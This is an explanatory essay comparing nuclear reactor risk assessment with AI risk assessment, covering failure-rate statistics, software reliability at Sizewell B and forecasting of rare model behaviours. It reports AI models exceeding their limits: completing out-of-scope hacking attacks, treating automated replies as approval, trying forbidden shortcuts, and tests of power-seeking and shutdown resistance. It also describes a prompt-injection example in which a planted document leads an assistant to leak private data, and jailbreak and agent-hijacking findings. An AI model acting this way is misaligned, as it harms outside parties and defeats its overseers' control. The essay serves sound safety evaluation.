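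AI developers use an approach similar to the one used in reactor security. A capability threshold such as "can guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon" assumes an attacker with a certain level of skill and concerns how much easier the system makes the attack. It is closer to a limit on difficulty than on frequency, so it has the same drawback as RIMES.

The outcomes are also far more varied than in a reactor. Jackson and colleagues point out that nuclear and aerospace engineers can specify and bound the ways their systems fail, whereas a general-purpose AI system works in open-ended settings. They cite the MIT AI Risk Repository, a large catalogue of risks that researchers have identified, many of which overlap.

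Lawmakers can define an end state by its size. In Jackson and colleagues' summary, California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, applies to risks that could contribute to events causing more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. An analyst can use these thresholds to decide which outcomes count, and they are more definite than the NRC's "large release", which is undefined. But they give little help in finding how such an outcome could happen, because an epidemic and a crippled payment system have no physical step in common, whereas damage to reactor fuel always involves overheating.

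### Adapting PRA to AI

The most detailed attempt to build a list anyway is the PRA for AI framework, which Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, set out for developers, evaluators and regulators. They start from a description of the AI system and its surroundings, divided into four categories:

- capabilities, such as planning or writing code
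- domain knowledge, such as expertise in biology or network security
- affordances, meaning what the system can reach and use, such as the internet
- impact domains, meaning the people, institutions and ecosystems that could suffer harm

Each category divides into groups, then individual aspects, then specific hazards. Assessors search these branches for dangerous scenarios in several ways. In "bottleneck analysis" they imagine one aspect at its highest plausible level, hold the others fixed, and ask what new harms become possible. They consider harms from dangerous capabilities as well as from poor performance on useful tasks. In more thorough assessments they also look at pairs of aspects, since a system that knows a lot about hacking is more worrying if it also has privileged access to a network.

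They then trace each scenario from its source to the harm. In one of Wisakanto and colleagues' examples, an AI assistant can store outside documents and consult them later. An attacker plants a document containing hidden instructions. When a routine question leads the assistant to retrieve it, the assistant follows the instructions and sends private data to an outsider. The framework breaks such a pathway into six elements: the source, the first hazard it creates, the intermediate steps, the mechanisms that spread or amplify the problem, the last hazard before the harm, and the area of life where the harm occurs. Assessors can follow the chain forward, as in an event tree, or backward from the harm, as in a fault tree.

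Next they rate severity on six levels, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and likelihood on nine. They estimate the likelihood of each step separately, then combine the estimates. With invented values, if the chance that a dangerous capability exists is 1 in 2, the chance that someone misuses it during the period is 1 in 10, and the chance that the misuse succeeds is 1 in 100, the scenario's likelihood is 1 in 2,000. A table converts each pair of ratings into a risk level from 0 to 9.

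Wisakanto and colleagues use broad bands because they think exact probabilities for unprecedented events would be false precision. Eight of the nine likelihood levels cover everything from even odds down to one in a trillion, so the average band spans a factor of about 30. Broad bands are an honest way to express rough judgments, but two systems in the same band could differ severalfold in risk, and one could meet a numerical target that the other misses.

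This framework also departs from reactor practice in how it combines scenarios. A reactor PRA adds up the frequencies of all its sequences, but this framework reports the highest risk level that any scenario reached. Taking the maximum keeps trivial scenarios from diluting a serious one, as they would in an average, and leaving out a minor scenario doesn't change the result. But many moderate scenarios can add up. If an assessor finds twenty unrelated scenarios, each with a likelihood of 1 in 2,000, the chance that at least one occurs is about 1 in 100, but the report card would show the level for 1 in 2,000. So the maximum can't be checked against a target for total risk.

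The framework mainly makes risk assessments easier to review. Assessors must write down their scenarios, evidence and assumptions, so someone else can point to a missing pathway or dispute a step. The framework also lists deliberate attacks and the model's own misbehaviour alongside ordinary mistakes, which the 1986 goals did not do. Its systematic search will probably find scenarios that a team working from the usual worries would miss, although that needs testing. The tool was an early spreadsheet version in its first user trials when Wisakanto and colleagues described it.

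The method doesn't guarantee a complete list of hazards. Its designers say nobody can enumerate all the ways AI could cause harm, and they treat the specific hazards in their lists as examples for assessors to add to. They chose breadth over depth because they would rather have "a mediocre answer to the right question" than a precise answer to the wrong one. Assessors decide for themselves when they have looked hard enough and record their reasons. The four categories organise the search, but they don't narrow it the way a reactor analyst can narrow a search to events that could overheat the fuel. Two careful teams could therefore assess the same system and finish with quite different scenarios.

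### Why current estimates may be lower bounds

Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Any AI risk model has to pick a small set of scenarios, and if that set covers only a fraction of the possible harms, the estimate of total risk will be too low. They conclude that many current methods may in effect produce "lower bound estimates of risk". They also found no objective criteria for when a set of scenarios is large enough.

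This is a cautious expert judgment rather than a measurement, since measuring the shortfall would require knowing the true total. It carries some weight because several people who wrote the paper, including Wisakanto, build such models. But "lower bound" is accurate only if the model doesn't overestimate the scenarios it includes. Wisakanto and colleagues, for example, tell a team that still disagrees after discussion to use the highest estimate, which may be too high. An assessment could therefore omit some risks and overestimate others, and nobody would know which error was larger.

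If the estimates are lower bounds, an assessor can use them to show that a system breaks a limit, but never that it complies. Suppose the limit is one catastrophic attack in 1,000 years. If two well-supported scenarios add up to one attack in 200 years, the system fails, whatever else is missing from the list. If they add up to one in 5,000 years, the assessor has learned very little about compliance. Jackson and colleagues therefore see these models as useful for finding the main pathways and comparing safeguards, but less suited to setting thresholds or assuring the public that a system is safe.

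### Where a shared list exists

The problem is less severe for cyber attacks. Security specialists share a public catalogue called MITRE ATT&CK, which describes the steps real attackers take, from first entry into a network to stealing or destroying data. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest using it to prompt ideas. For example, an assessor who reads the entry on phishing may think of an AI system that writes a convincing personal message to each target. Other researchers have built quantified cyber risk models around the catalogue's steps. The catalogue gives cyber analysts some of the help that reactor analysts get from earlier PRAs, because two teams can compare lists and see what one of them left out.

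Even in cybersecurity, the coverage is partial. Jackson and colleagues note that existing frameworks were built around human attackers and don't account for AI systems acting as attackers. Attackers and defenders also change their methods from month to month, so a list can go out of date, while the physics of a reactor core stays the same.

Jackson and colleagues know of no equivalent catalogue for chemical and biological weapons or for loss of control. A biological attack should be the easier of these to map, because every attacker has to obtain a pathogen, produce enough of it and spread it. But there have been few attacks to learn from, and a detailed public catalogue could help attackers. Specialists may have to keep a good list secret, as the NRC does with its design basis threat, and then few outsiders could check it for gaps.

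Loss of control has no established sequence of steps, and Jackson and colleagues point out that there are no historical cases from which to build one. An analyst could still work backward from loss of control, as reactor engineers do from overheated fuel. The model would have to have access to something that matters and act against its operators' wishes, and the operators would have to fail to stop it in time. Each of these conditions could come about in many ways, and a capable model might find one that nobody had listed.

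## Measuring how often the parts fail

Analysts can calculate a frequency from a list of accident sequences only if they have a rate for each event in those sequences. For reactors, they can look up most of these rates because American plants have spent decades recording which parts failed, how often crews started each part and how long it ran.

### Where the rates come from

Idaho National Laboratory, a government research centre that works for the NRC, publishes average failure rates for the whole American fleet. *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events* (Eide, Wierman and colleagues, 2007) relied mostly on data from 1998 to 2002. The third update, published under the same title (Ma, Wierman and Kvarfordt, 2021), relied mostly on data from 2006 to 2020. The NRC puts the rates into its own risk models of the operating plants. Its staff use these models to judge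 how serious an incident was and to check operators' calculations.

The tables cover four kinds of event: a part failing when the plant needs it, such as a pump that doesn't start or stops too soon; a part being out of service for testing or maintenance; unusual demands that arise in real emergencies, such as restarting a pump that has already run once; and initiating events.

Most of the records come from a database run by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body. Laboratory staff review the entries, reclassify many of the failures and correct suspect counts of starts and running hours. Only the institute's members can see the raw records, so an outsider can redo the arithmetic but can't check whether staff were right to count a particular sticking valve as a failure. Operators can object, and in 2020 the owners of pressurised water reactors sent the NRC a list of complaints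 about the data. The staff accepted some of them and changed the analysis.

The laboratory also has to decide how far back to look. Older data would give it more failures to count, but the industry has improved since the 1980s, so old failures make today's plants look worse than they are. According to the NRC's *Industry Average Parameter Estimates*, the 2021 update switched to the latest 15 years in response to industry comments, as a compromise between reflecting recent performance and having enough data. Analysts still use older data for rare initiating events. *NRC Reactor Operating Experience Analysis and Trend Summary* (Ma, 2024) reports that the laboratory revises the averages about every five years.

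### An emergency generator, worked through

Between 2006 and 2020, crews at 95 plants tried to start 234 emergency diesel generators 61,363 times, and the generators failed to start 136 times. That is about one failure in 450 attempts, close to the one in 500 in the earlier example.

The true chance of failure is uncertain and varies between plants, so the tables give a range of values with a probability for each. For failures on demand, such as a failure to start, analysts use a beta distribution. Its parameters, α and β, work roughly like hypothetical counts of failures and successes, and its mean is α/(α+β). For failures per hour or per year, they use a gamma distribution, which works like a record of α failures in β hours or years and has a mean of α/β.

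For a generator failing to start, Ma and colleagues give α = 23.8 and β = 10,700. The mean failure probability is 0.00222, and there is a 90 percent chance that the true value lies between 0.00153 and 0.00302 (about one in 650 and one in 330).

The 136 real failures became 23.8 imaginary ones because the analysts fitted the distribution to the plants' separate records, a method called empirical Bayes. The resulting range includes the differences between plants, which matter when someone wants to estimate the rate at one of them. If the analysts had treated all the generators as identical, they would have added half a failure and half a success to the real record, a standard way of assuming very little beforehand. The range would then have been narrower, from 0.0019 to 0.0025.

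Starting is also only part of the job. The generators failed 172 times in 53,343 hours of early running, when they had to take up the electrical load and keep going for an hour. They failed another 155 times in 137,584 hours of later running. The published means are 3.31 failures per 1,000 for the first hour and 1.18 per 1,000 for each hour after that. If a plant needs its generator for eight hours, the chance of failure is therefore about

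2.22 + 3.31 + (7 × 1.18) = 13.8 per 1,000

or one in 72. An analyst who counted only failed starts would make the generator look six times more reliable than it is. The length of the blackout matters too. Ma reports that losses of grid power at running reactors became less frequent between 2013 and 2022, but that losses of grid power in general have been lasting longer since 1997.

### Adding one plant's own record

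An operator who wants a figure for one plant can combine the industry's distribution with the plant's own record. This is Bayesian updating, and with a beta distribution it takes only addition. If a plant has x failures in n starts, α becomes α + x and β becomes β + n − x.

Take a hypothetical plant with two generators. The fleet averaged about 17.5 starts per generator per year, so this plant would make about 175 starts in five years. Suppose three of them failed. On its own record, the plant's failure rate would be one in 58, nearly eight times the industry average. The updated mean is

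(23.8 + 3) / (10,723.8 + 175) = 0.00246

or one in 407, which is only 11 percent above the industry figure.

The plant's record changes the estimate only slightly because the industry's distribution carries as much weight as 10,724 starts, which this plant would take about 300 years to make. Three failures in 175 starts is also weaker evidence than it seems. A plant with an average failure rate would have a record at least that bad about 0.7 percent of the time, so among 95 such plants, luck alone would give at least one of them such a record in about half of all five-year periods. The plant's engineers should still look for a fault after the third failure, because the estimate changes too slowly to serve as an alarm.

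A plant's own record shifts the estimate much further when the industry's record is thin. Some plants have a separate station blackout generator, for a blackout in which the emergency generators also fail. The tables have data on five of these, with 14 failures in 625 starts, and the resulting distribution (α = 0.975, β = 32.2) has the weight of only 33 starts. If the hypothetical plant had the same three failures in 175 starts with this type of generator, its updated mean would be one in 52, close to its own record of one in 58.

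So the choice of starting distribution matters, and analysts disagree about it. Eide and colleagues sometimes used wide distributions to give a plant's own data more weight. The later updates dropped these because the rates are used mainly in the NRC's risk models, where wide distributions made the core damage frequency too uncertain. That choice is reasonable, but it means the stated uncertainty in a plant's total depends partly on a statistical convention.

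### What the method takes for granted

Analysts who pool records assume that the parts are similar. Station blackout generators fail to start ten times as often as emergency diesel generators. If analysts had pooled the two types, the combined rate would have been one in 413. Nobody would notice from that figure that it was nearly right for the 234 emergency generators but about nine times too low for the five station blackout generators.

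The method also assumes that past starts happened under conditions like those in an accident, but most of the starts are tests. Ma and colleagues warn that rates taken mainly from tests may not apply to the unusual demands of a real emergency. For relief valves, which open to let off excess pressure, they counted only real demands, which better reflect how the valves perform in place but are much scarcer. For one type of relief valve on the reactor's cooling system, 33 years of data included only 377 demands and four failures to open.

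Finally, the method assumes that failure is random, so each start has the same chance of failing whatever happened on the last one. Bad fuel delivered to both of a plant's generators breaks this assumption. Analysts treat such common-cause failures separately.

Some failure rates have little or no data behind them. One common type of valve never failed to open in 44,791 demands. Adding the standard half-failure gives a mean rate of about one in 90,000, but the top of the 90 percent range is roughly a thousand times the bottom. Valve ruptures have no failure counts, and the published mean for a large external leak is 7 percent of the mean for a small one. For a safety relief valve that has to close after passing water, the analysts found the highest failure rates in another database and assumed one in ten. Some inputs are judgments even in an industry this well documented, but most of the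 important equipment has failed often enough for analysts to estimate its failure rate from recorded failures.

### Forecasting rare AI behaviour from small samples

The nearest equivalent of starting a generator is giving an AI model a request, and a failure is a response that the developer doesn't want. AI has an advantage here because a developer can run thousands of tests in an afternoon and every copy of the model is identical. But requests vary far more than generator starts do, and the worst responses may come up once in many millions of requests.

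*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate from a small test how often these rare responses will occur. Suppose a developer tries 100 requests for dangerous information and the model refuses them all. Those refusals alone seem to give little indication of what the next 100,000 requests will produce. But a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, and a request that it refuses 9,999 times may succeed on the 10,000th. The method therefore measures each request's "elicitation probability", the chance that it produces the bad response, to show which requests came closest to succeeding.

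They then found that with every tenfold increase in the number of requests, the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability moves closer to zero by about the same proportion. As an invented example, suppose the most dangerous of 100 requests works one time in a million, and the most dangerous of 1,000 works one time in 10,000. The natural logarithm has moved a third of the way to zero, from −13.8 to −9.2. If the trend continues, it will be −6.1 for 10,000 requests and −4.1 for 100,000, so the most dangerous request should work about one time in 460 and one time in 60, respectively. The researchers fit this trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

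In the main experiment, a model generated 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of these to forecast the most dangerous request among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They did this for two Claude models and for the versions of those models before safety training. To save computation, they usually calculated the chance of one specific harmful answer instead of sampling many answers.

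The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when 900 requests were used to predict 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that extrapolates from typical requests. A forecast that is too low makes a developer feel safer than it should.

The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72 percent figure, the other 28 percent must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. These errors mostly concern tiny probabilities. They would matter for checking a numerical target for rare events, because such a target is itself a tiny probability, but they don't mean that the method called a harmless model dangerous.

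Forecasts of how many requests would pass a set danger level did better, and were off by a factor of about six or seven. When the researchers sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, they correctly predicted 75 percent of the time whether at least one request would succeed more than half the time. They also tested whether different instructions from an app developer would lead a model to seek power or resist being switched off. The forecasts worked there too, but the model was answering multiple-choice questions, and the researchers caution that it may act differently when it has more freedom.

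Small risks from individual requests can also add up. If each of 100,000 requests has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63 percent, although no single request would look alarming. Jones and colleagues saw this effect in their experiments.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) tests a related idea on 7,725 questions, made up of 25 paraphrases each of 309 questions. It estimates the risk of each question in 30 percent of the set and uses the results to model the risk in the remaining 70 percent. If a share F of the first group has a risk below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new questions has a risk above it is 1 − Fⁿ. With F at 99.9 percent and n at 1,000, that chance is 63 percent. The paper reports that the method works on the unseen questions. This is a fairly easy test,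 because the second group is only about twice as large as the first, and both groups contain the same questions in different words unless the paraphrases of each question were kept together.

In both experiments, the second set of requests, labelled "deployment", came from the same source as the first, so neither experiment compares a forecast with what happened after a product's release. This is like predicting the results of half of a generator's monthly tests from the other half. It's a necessary check of the method, but it can't show whether the tests resemble a real blackout.

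The system card for GPT-6 Astra describes a simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. These tasks come from real work, so they should be a better sample of real use than prompts written for a test. But even if a given failure appeared in none of them, the 3/N rule would show only that it happens less than once in 18,000 tasks, which still allows 55 failures a day at a million tasks a day.

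### One event a year at a billion uses a day

Jones and colleagues say that deployed language models process billions of requests a day. A system that processes one billion a day processes 365 billion a year. If society will accept one harmful event of a given kind each year, the probability of that event per request can be at most 1 in 365 billion, or about 3 in a trillion.

To confirm that by testing alone, the developer would need about 1.1 trillion runs without a failure, by the 3/N rule. That equals three years of the system's real traffic, and the system would probably be obsolete before testing finished. At a tenth of a cent per run, the tests would cost $1.1 billion. They would also have to be representative of real use, and people would have time to check only a tiny fraction of the outputs by hand.

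The method of Jones and colleagues would replace most of these runs with extrapolation. They tested it on sets up to 1,000 times larger than the initial sample, and they argue that much larger deployments need only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic scale. But going from 1,000 requests to a year's traffic means extrapolating by a factor of 365 million. The trend would have to hold over nearly nine tenfold steps, and the experiments covered at most three. It might not hold, because a request that comes up once in a billion may differ in kind from those in the sample. For example, it could be in an unusual format that the model's safety training never covered, and the ten most dangerous of 1,000 ordinary requests would contain no sign of it. Jones and colleagues also warn that the sample may be too small to capture the extreme tail.

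Nuclear engineers would split the event into parts. Suppose, with invented values, that the model produces a dangerous answer one time in 100,000, the safeguards miss one in 1,000 of these, and 3 in 10,000 of those missed lead to serious harm. The product is 3 in a trillion. By the 3/N rule, 300,000 runs with no dangerous answer would support the first rate, and 3,000 dangerous answers, all blocked, would support the second. Tests on that scale are feasible, but the third rate depends on what people do with the answer, which a developer can't test at all. The multiplication also fails if the requests that draw dangerous answers from the model tend to get past the safeguards too.

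### One model with several failure rates

High rates are much easier to measure, and some AI misbehaviour is common. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gave OpenAI's models hacking tasks in a simulated network, with the company's protections against hacking switched off. It counted the runs in which a model completed an attack on software outside the limits of its task. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports rates of 29.2 percent for GPT-6 Astra, 6.3 percent for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, and zero for the older GPT-5.5.

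When rates are this high, even a small sample can show that something is wrong. The two percentages would fit 48 runs per model, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol. If that was the sample, the 95 percent confidence interval would be about 18 to 43 percent for Astra and 2 to 17 percent for Sol. GPT-5.5's zero would be compatible with a true rate of up to 6 percent, which is the rate observed for Sol. Astra's higher rate would therefore probably not be due to chance, but the difference between the two older models could be.

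The conditions to which the 29.2 percent applies are less clear. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgment. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A different reply might have produced a different rate. When AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only listed parts of the network were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed attacks. AISI named awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of its results.

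AISI reports that Astra does this kind of attack more often than earlier OpenAI models, but OpenAI's own tests ranked Astra and Sol in the opposite order. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a security company's blog post, quotes OpenAI as saying that Sol "went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time" while Astra never did. OpenAI's safety overview for Astra also says that, in its alignment evaluations, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall.

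Both findings could be true, because Astra may respect limits better in most situations and still be more willing to attack in the one AISI built. But a regulator who had seen only one finding would have wrongly predicted the other.

AISI has also measured rule-breaking in other tests. In one series, models had to find hidden strings of text in simulated computer systems, and The Decoder reports that all five models tried shortcuts or forbidden actions in some runs. GPT-5.4 did so most often, in 67 of 475 runs (14.1 percent), and Claude Mythos Preview did so least often, in 7.8 percent. In another set of 122 runs, agents had access to the live internet. AISI found that they went beyond the limits of the test in ten runs, one of the 35 with Sol and nine of the 43 with Mythos 5.

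| Test | What counted as a failure | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, simulated network | Completed an attack outside the task's limits | 0% | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| AISI, hidden strings | Tried to get round the rules | 11.4% | 12.6% | – |
| AISI, live internet | Acted beyond the limits of the test | – | 2.9% | – |
| OpenAI's own measure | Went beyond the authorised target | – | 48% | 0% |

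Sol's rate varies by a factor of 17 across these tests. Some of the variation comes from the small number of live runs, and some from different definitions of failure, since trying a shortcut is much less serious than completing an attack. The nuclear tables can list "fails to start" separately from "fails to run" because everyone agrees on what each means, but AI testers have no agreed set of failures.

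Even with one definition, the rate depends on the mix of requests. Suppose a model misbehaves once in a million ordinary requests and once in 1,000 long tasks that it does alone. If long tasks make up 1 percent of the test but 10 percent of real use, the measured rate will be about nine times too low. A developer who knew the real mix could correct the estimate by weighting the two rates. But the mix changes after release as customers find new uses, and Jones and colleagues list this change among the problems they did not study.

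The record of one model is also a poor guide to the next. AISI's rates for GPT-5.5 and Sol averaged about 3 percent, and the rate for the next model, Astra, was nearly ten times that. For emergency diesel generators, the top of the 90 percent range is only twice the bottom. Capabilities can change even more sharply. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* describes an AISI test in which a model has to break into a simulated company network. Sol failed every attempt, while Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs and the later GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. A setup error gave both Astra models more initial access than AISI had intended, which may have made the test easier for them. Still, anyone who had concluded from Sol's failures that OpenAI's models couldn't do this would have been wrong by the next major release.

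### Attackers choose their requests

A diesel generator's failure rate doesn't depend on who starts it, but an attacker who wants something from an AI system will keep changing the request until it works and then reuse it.

Suppose one request in a million gets past a model's safeguards. A developer who tests 100,000 random requests has about a 90 percent chance of finding none. An attacker who finds such a request, or copies it from someone else, may succeed nearly every time. The developer's estimate is accurate for random requests but doesn't predict this attacker's success rate. Jones and colleagues partly address this problem by forecasting the most dangerous request in a large set instead of the average one. But the requests in their sets came from a fixed process, and they note that real adversaries may adapt to the model.

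Testers can measure how much effort an attack takes. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, on AISI's 2025 trends report, reports that AISI found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. The time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats a model's safety rules across many requests, rose from minutes to several hours over successive models. That is real progress, but these times measure how hard an attack is, as Sandia's method does for nuclear plants, so they don't give a failure rate.

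Estimates of difficulty can also be badly wrong. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government body, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. The testers at first thought attackers couldn't exploit the flaws. After further work, they combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the attack succeeded about half the time.

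## Software in reactors, where failure data is missing

The nuclear industry has had to assess software without a useful record of failures. In the 1980s, British engineers planned a computer-based protection system for a new reactor, Sizewell B in Suffolk. Such a system compares readings like temperature and pressure with set limits. When a reading crosses its limit, the system drops the control rods to shut down the reactor and, if necessary, starts the emergency cooling. The computer's circuit boards and power supplies break at random, as pumps do, and analysts can count those failures. The software doesn't wear out, so analysts have no comparable failures to count.

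A program fails when it receives a combination of readings that its programmers handled wrongly. The mistake is in every copy from the first day. Sizewell B's computer system has four channels and acts when two of them agree, so it still works if one channel loses power. But if all four channels run the same program, they can all fail in the same way at the same moment.

Failure records from other plants help little, because a different program has different faults and the same program may run under different conditions elsewhere. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that an operating system's reliability differs greatly between sites, and that nobody knew how to work out one site's failure rate from another's. Software also lacks the continuity that other engineers rely on. A beam that holds twice its expected load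 will hold the expected load, but a program that responds correctly at 300 and 302 degrees can still fail at 301.

### How far testing can go

Although a program's faults stay the same, the inputs that trigger them arrive unpredictably, so engineers can still give its failures a probability. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to confirm a very low probability by testing. Like the 3/N rule, their calculation assumes that failures arrive at a constant average rate. They considered a system allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, such as a long flight. A program that just meets this requirement fails on average once in 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average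 of 114 years for a single failure, and one failure is too few for a confident estimate.

Fixing faults during testing doesn't shorten the testing enough. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which a program's failure rate fell from 98 percent of inputs after the first fix to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If the trend continued and the program handled ten inputs a second, it would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years.

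Testing brings diminishing returns because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. In data from some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault worse than the old one.

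Littlewood and Strigini also calculated that if someone with no earlier opinion of a program sees it run for T hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is T/(T + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and about a one-in-1,000 chance of lasting another million. To have an even chance of lasting another billion hours, it must first run for a billion hours without failing.

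An assessor who already had good reason to trust the program would need less testing. The developer's record is one possible reason, but it is usually too short. If the assessor knew nothing about a development method beforehand, and the method has met its target on all n projects so far, the chance that it meets the target on the next one is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, there is still a one-in-12 chance that the next project falls short. Even this calculation assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to measure how similar two programs are.

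Reactor protection is an easier case than flight control because the system rarely has to act. Engineers therefore express its reliability as a probability of failure on demand, the chance that it doesn't work when the plant needs it. *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, gives about 46,000 tests without a failure as the number needed to show a failure probability of one in 10,000 with 99 percent confidence. At five minutes a test, that takes 160 days on one machine. Showing one in 10 million would take more than 400 years.

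Those 46,000 tests count only if testers draw them at random, in proportion to how often each kind of demand arises in the plant. The system must also start every test in the same state and be configured as it is in service. Testers need an "oracle", a way of knowing the right response to each test, which ONR warns can be hard to create. They must retest the system after correcting any failure.

### What British regulators accepted at Sizewell B

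In June 1989 a minister told Parliament that Sizewell B would have two protection systems. The primary system would use computers and protect against all faults. The secondary system would have no computers and cover "the less unlikely faults" (Hansard, 1989). Two years later, another minister said that the nuclear inspectorate would not let the operator, Nuclear Electric, use the software until the company had made an acceptable safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for its purpose) (Hansard, *Sizewell B*). The reactor started up in 1995.

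ONR says the two systems together had to achieve a failure probability of one in 10 million per demand. This typically combined one in 1,000 for the computer with one in 10,000 for the simpler hardware. The computer was the more capable system and protected against every fault, but its claimed reliability was lower. ONR describes justifying the combined figure as a major issue during design and construction. The justification relied on the secondary system being simple and based on hardware.

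The combined figure applied only to faults that both systems covered. Suppose, with invented frequencies, that both systems guard against a common fault that occurs once in ten years. Protection against that fault would then fail once in 100 million years. If only the computer guards against a fault that occurs once in 10,000 years, protection would fail once in 10 million years. The weaker reliability claim for the computer is tolerable in that case because the plant so rarely depends on the computer alone.

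Daly and Orme (1992), in *The reliability of the Sizewell `B´ reactor protection system*, report that common-mode failure rates, not random breakdowns, limited the claims for both systems. These are the rates at which all of a system's channels would fail together, and analysts assigned them. For the primary system, the assigned rate therefore mattered more to the estimate than the breakdowns engineers could count.

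Analysts also checked the finished software with static analysis, which examines code without running it and can find inconsistencies that tests miss. *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System* (Ward, 1993) describes this work.

### The limit on what an operator may claim

Littlewood and Strigini cite a 1991 draft guide from the British nuclear inspectorate under which nobody could assume a failure probability below one in 10,000 for safety-critical software. More than 30 years later, the Office for Nuclear Regulation still applies that limit to any single computer-based safety system, though it says advances in software engineering could justify a lower figure.

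ONR's guidance doesn't let operators claim a failure probability below about 0.3 for a system unless they provide a robust justification. With suitable evidence, the limit is one in 100 for a system in the least important safety class, one in 1,000 for the middle class, and one in 10,000 for the top class.

The limit reflects what evidence can show about a program. A program may contain no faults, but nobody can demonstrate that, so the operator plans as if it will fail one time in 10,000. The rule is robust because it doesn't depend on an estimate of the program's true failure rate.

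It also creates a problem for PRA, which normally uses best estimates, because a one-in-10,000 claim that operators must support with 99 percent confidence is deliberately pessimistic. For a best estimate at 50 percent confidence, ONR accepts about 7,000 clean tests instead of 46,000, and it sometimes lets operators use a figure below one in 10,000, but only in the PRA. A research report published by ONR found too little guidance on producing best estimates for software. As a result, software failures could artificially dominate the results, and an operator might spend money on software when a valve posed the larger danger.

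American analysts have the same gap. They commonly model software failure as a common-cause event and choose its probability largely by judgement, because the NRC has not settled on a standard way to calculate it. The agency has relied more on a design rule. Since 1993, it has expected applicants for new digital systems to assume that a shared software fault disables the protection system and show that the plant can cope by a different means.

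### Why the backup has to be different in kind

A cheaper solution would be to have separate teams each write a version of the program from the same specification, and let the computers vote. If three versions each fail on one input in a million, and fail independently, at least two fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli show that this result depends entirely on the assumption that the versions fail independently.

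In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They ran a million inputs through 27 versions, which failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too.

Suppose that 1 percent of demands are hard, that each of two versions independently fails on one hard demand in ten, and that neither fails on the rest. Each version then has an overall failure rate of one in 1,000. Multiplying the two rates gives one in a million, but the versions fail together on one demand in 10,000, a hundred times more often.

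Tests can show that versions of an unreliable program tend to fail together, but they can't rule this out for reliable programs. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the versions fail together once in 10 million hours. Testers could run the system for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure. If they took that as proof that the versions fail independently, they would calculate a joint failure rate about a thousand times too low.

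*Modelling software design diversity*, a later review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, found clear evidence that using separate versions gives some gain in reliability over a single version, but no agreement on how much. ONR calls it an open question whether anyone can demonstrate that two complex computer systems are independent enough to multiply their failure probabilities. Where a plant needs a failure probability below one in 10,000, ONR therefore expects a simple hardware backup. It may accept two different computer systems as a special case, after a detailed review of everything that could make them fail together.

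Simplicity matters more here than avoiding software. Littlewood and Strigini warn that building a system in hardware instead of software is usually no solution if the hardware has to do an equally complicated job, because complicated hardware has design faults too. A metal strip that bends with heat makes a more trustworthy thermostat than a computer because it is much simpler.

### Evidence about how engineers wrote the software

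Regulators also look at how a program was written. In a common position published by ONR, nuclear regulators from several countries say that testing the finished code is not enough, because the methods used to specify, design and write it also matter.

ONR divides this evidence in two. "Production excellence" means that the supplier followed good practice from the first specification to the final tests, and checked each stage against the one before. "Independent confidence building" means that people outside the supplier examine the finished product, preferably with different methods. If they find many faults, the operator has to correct them, work out why the supplier's process let them through, and look for similar faults elsewhere.

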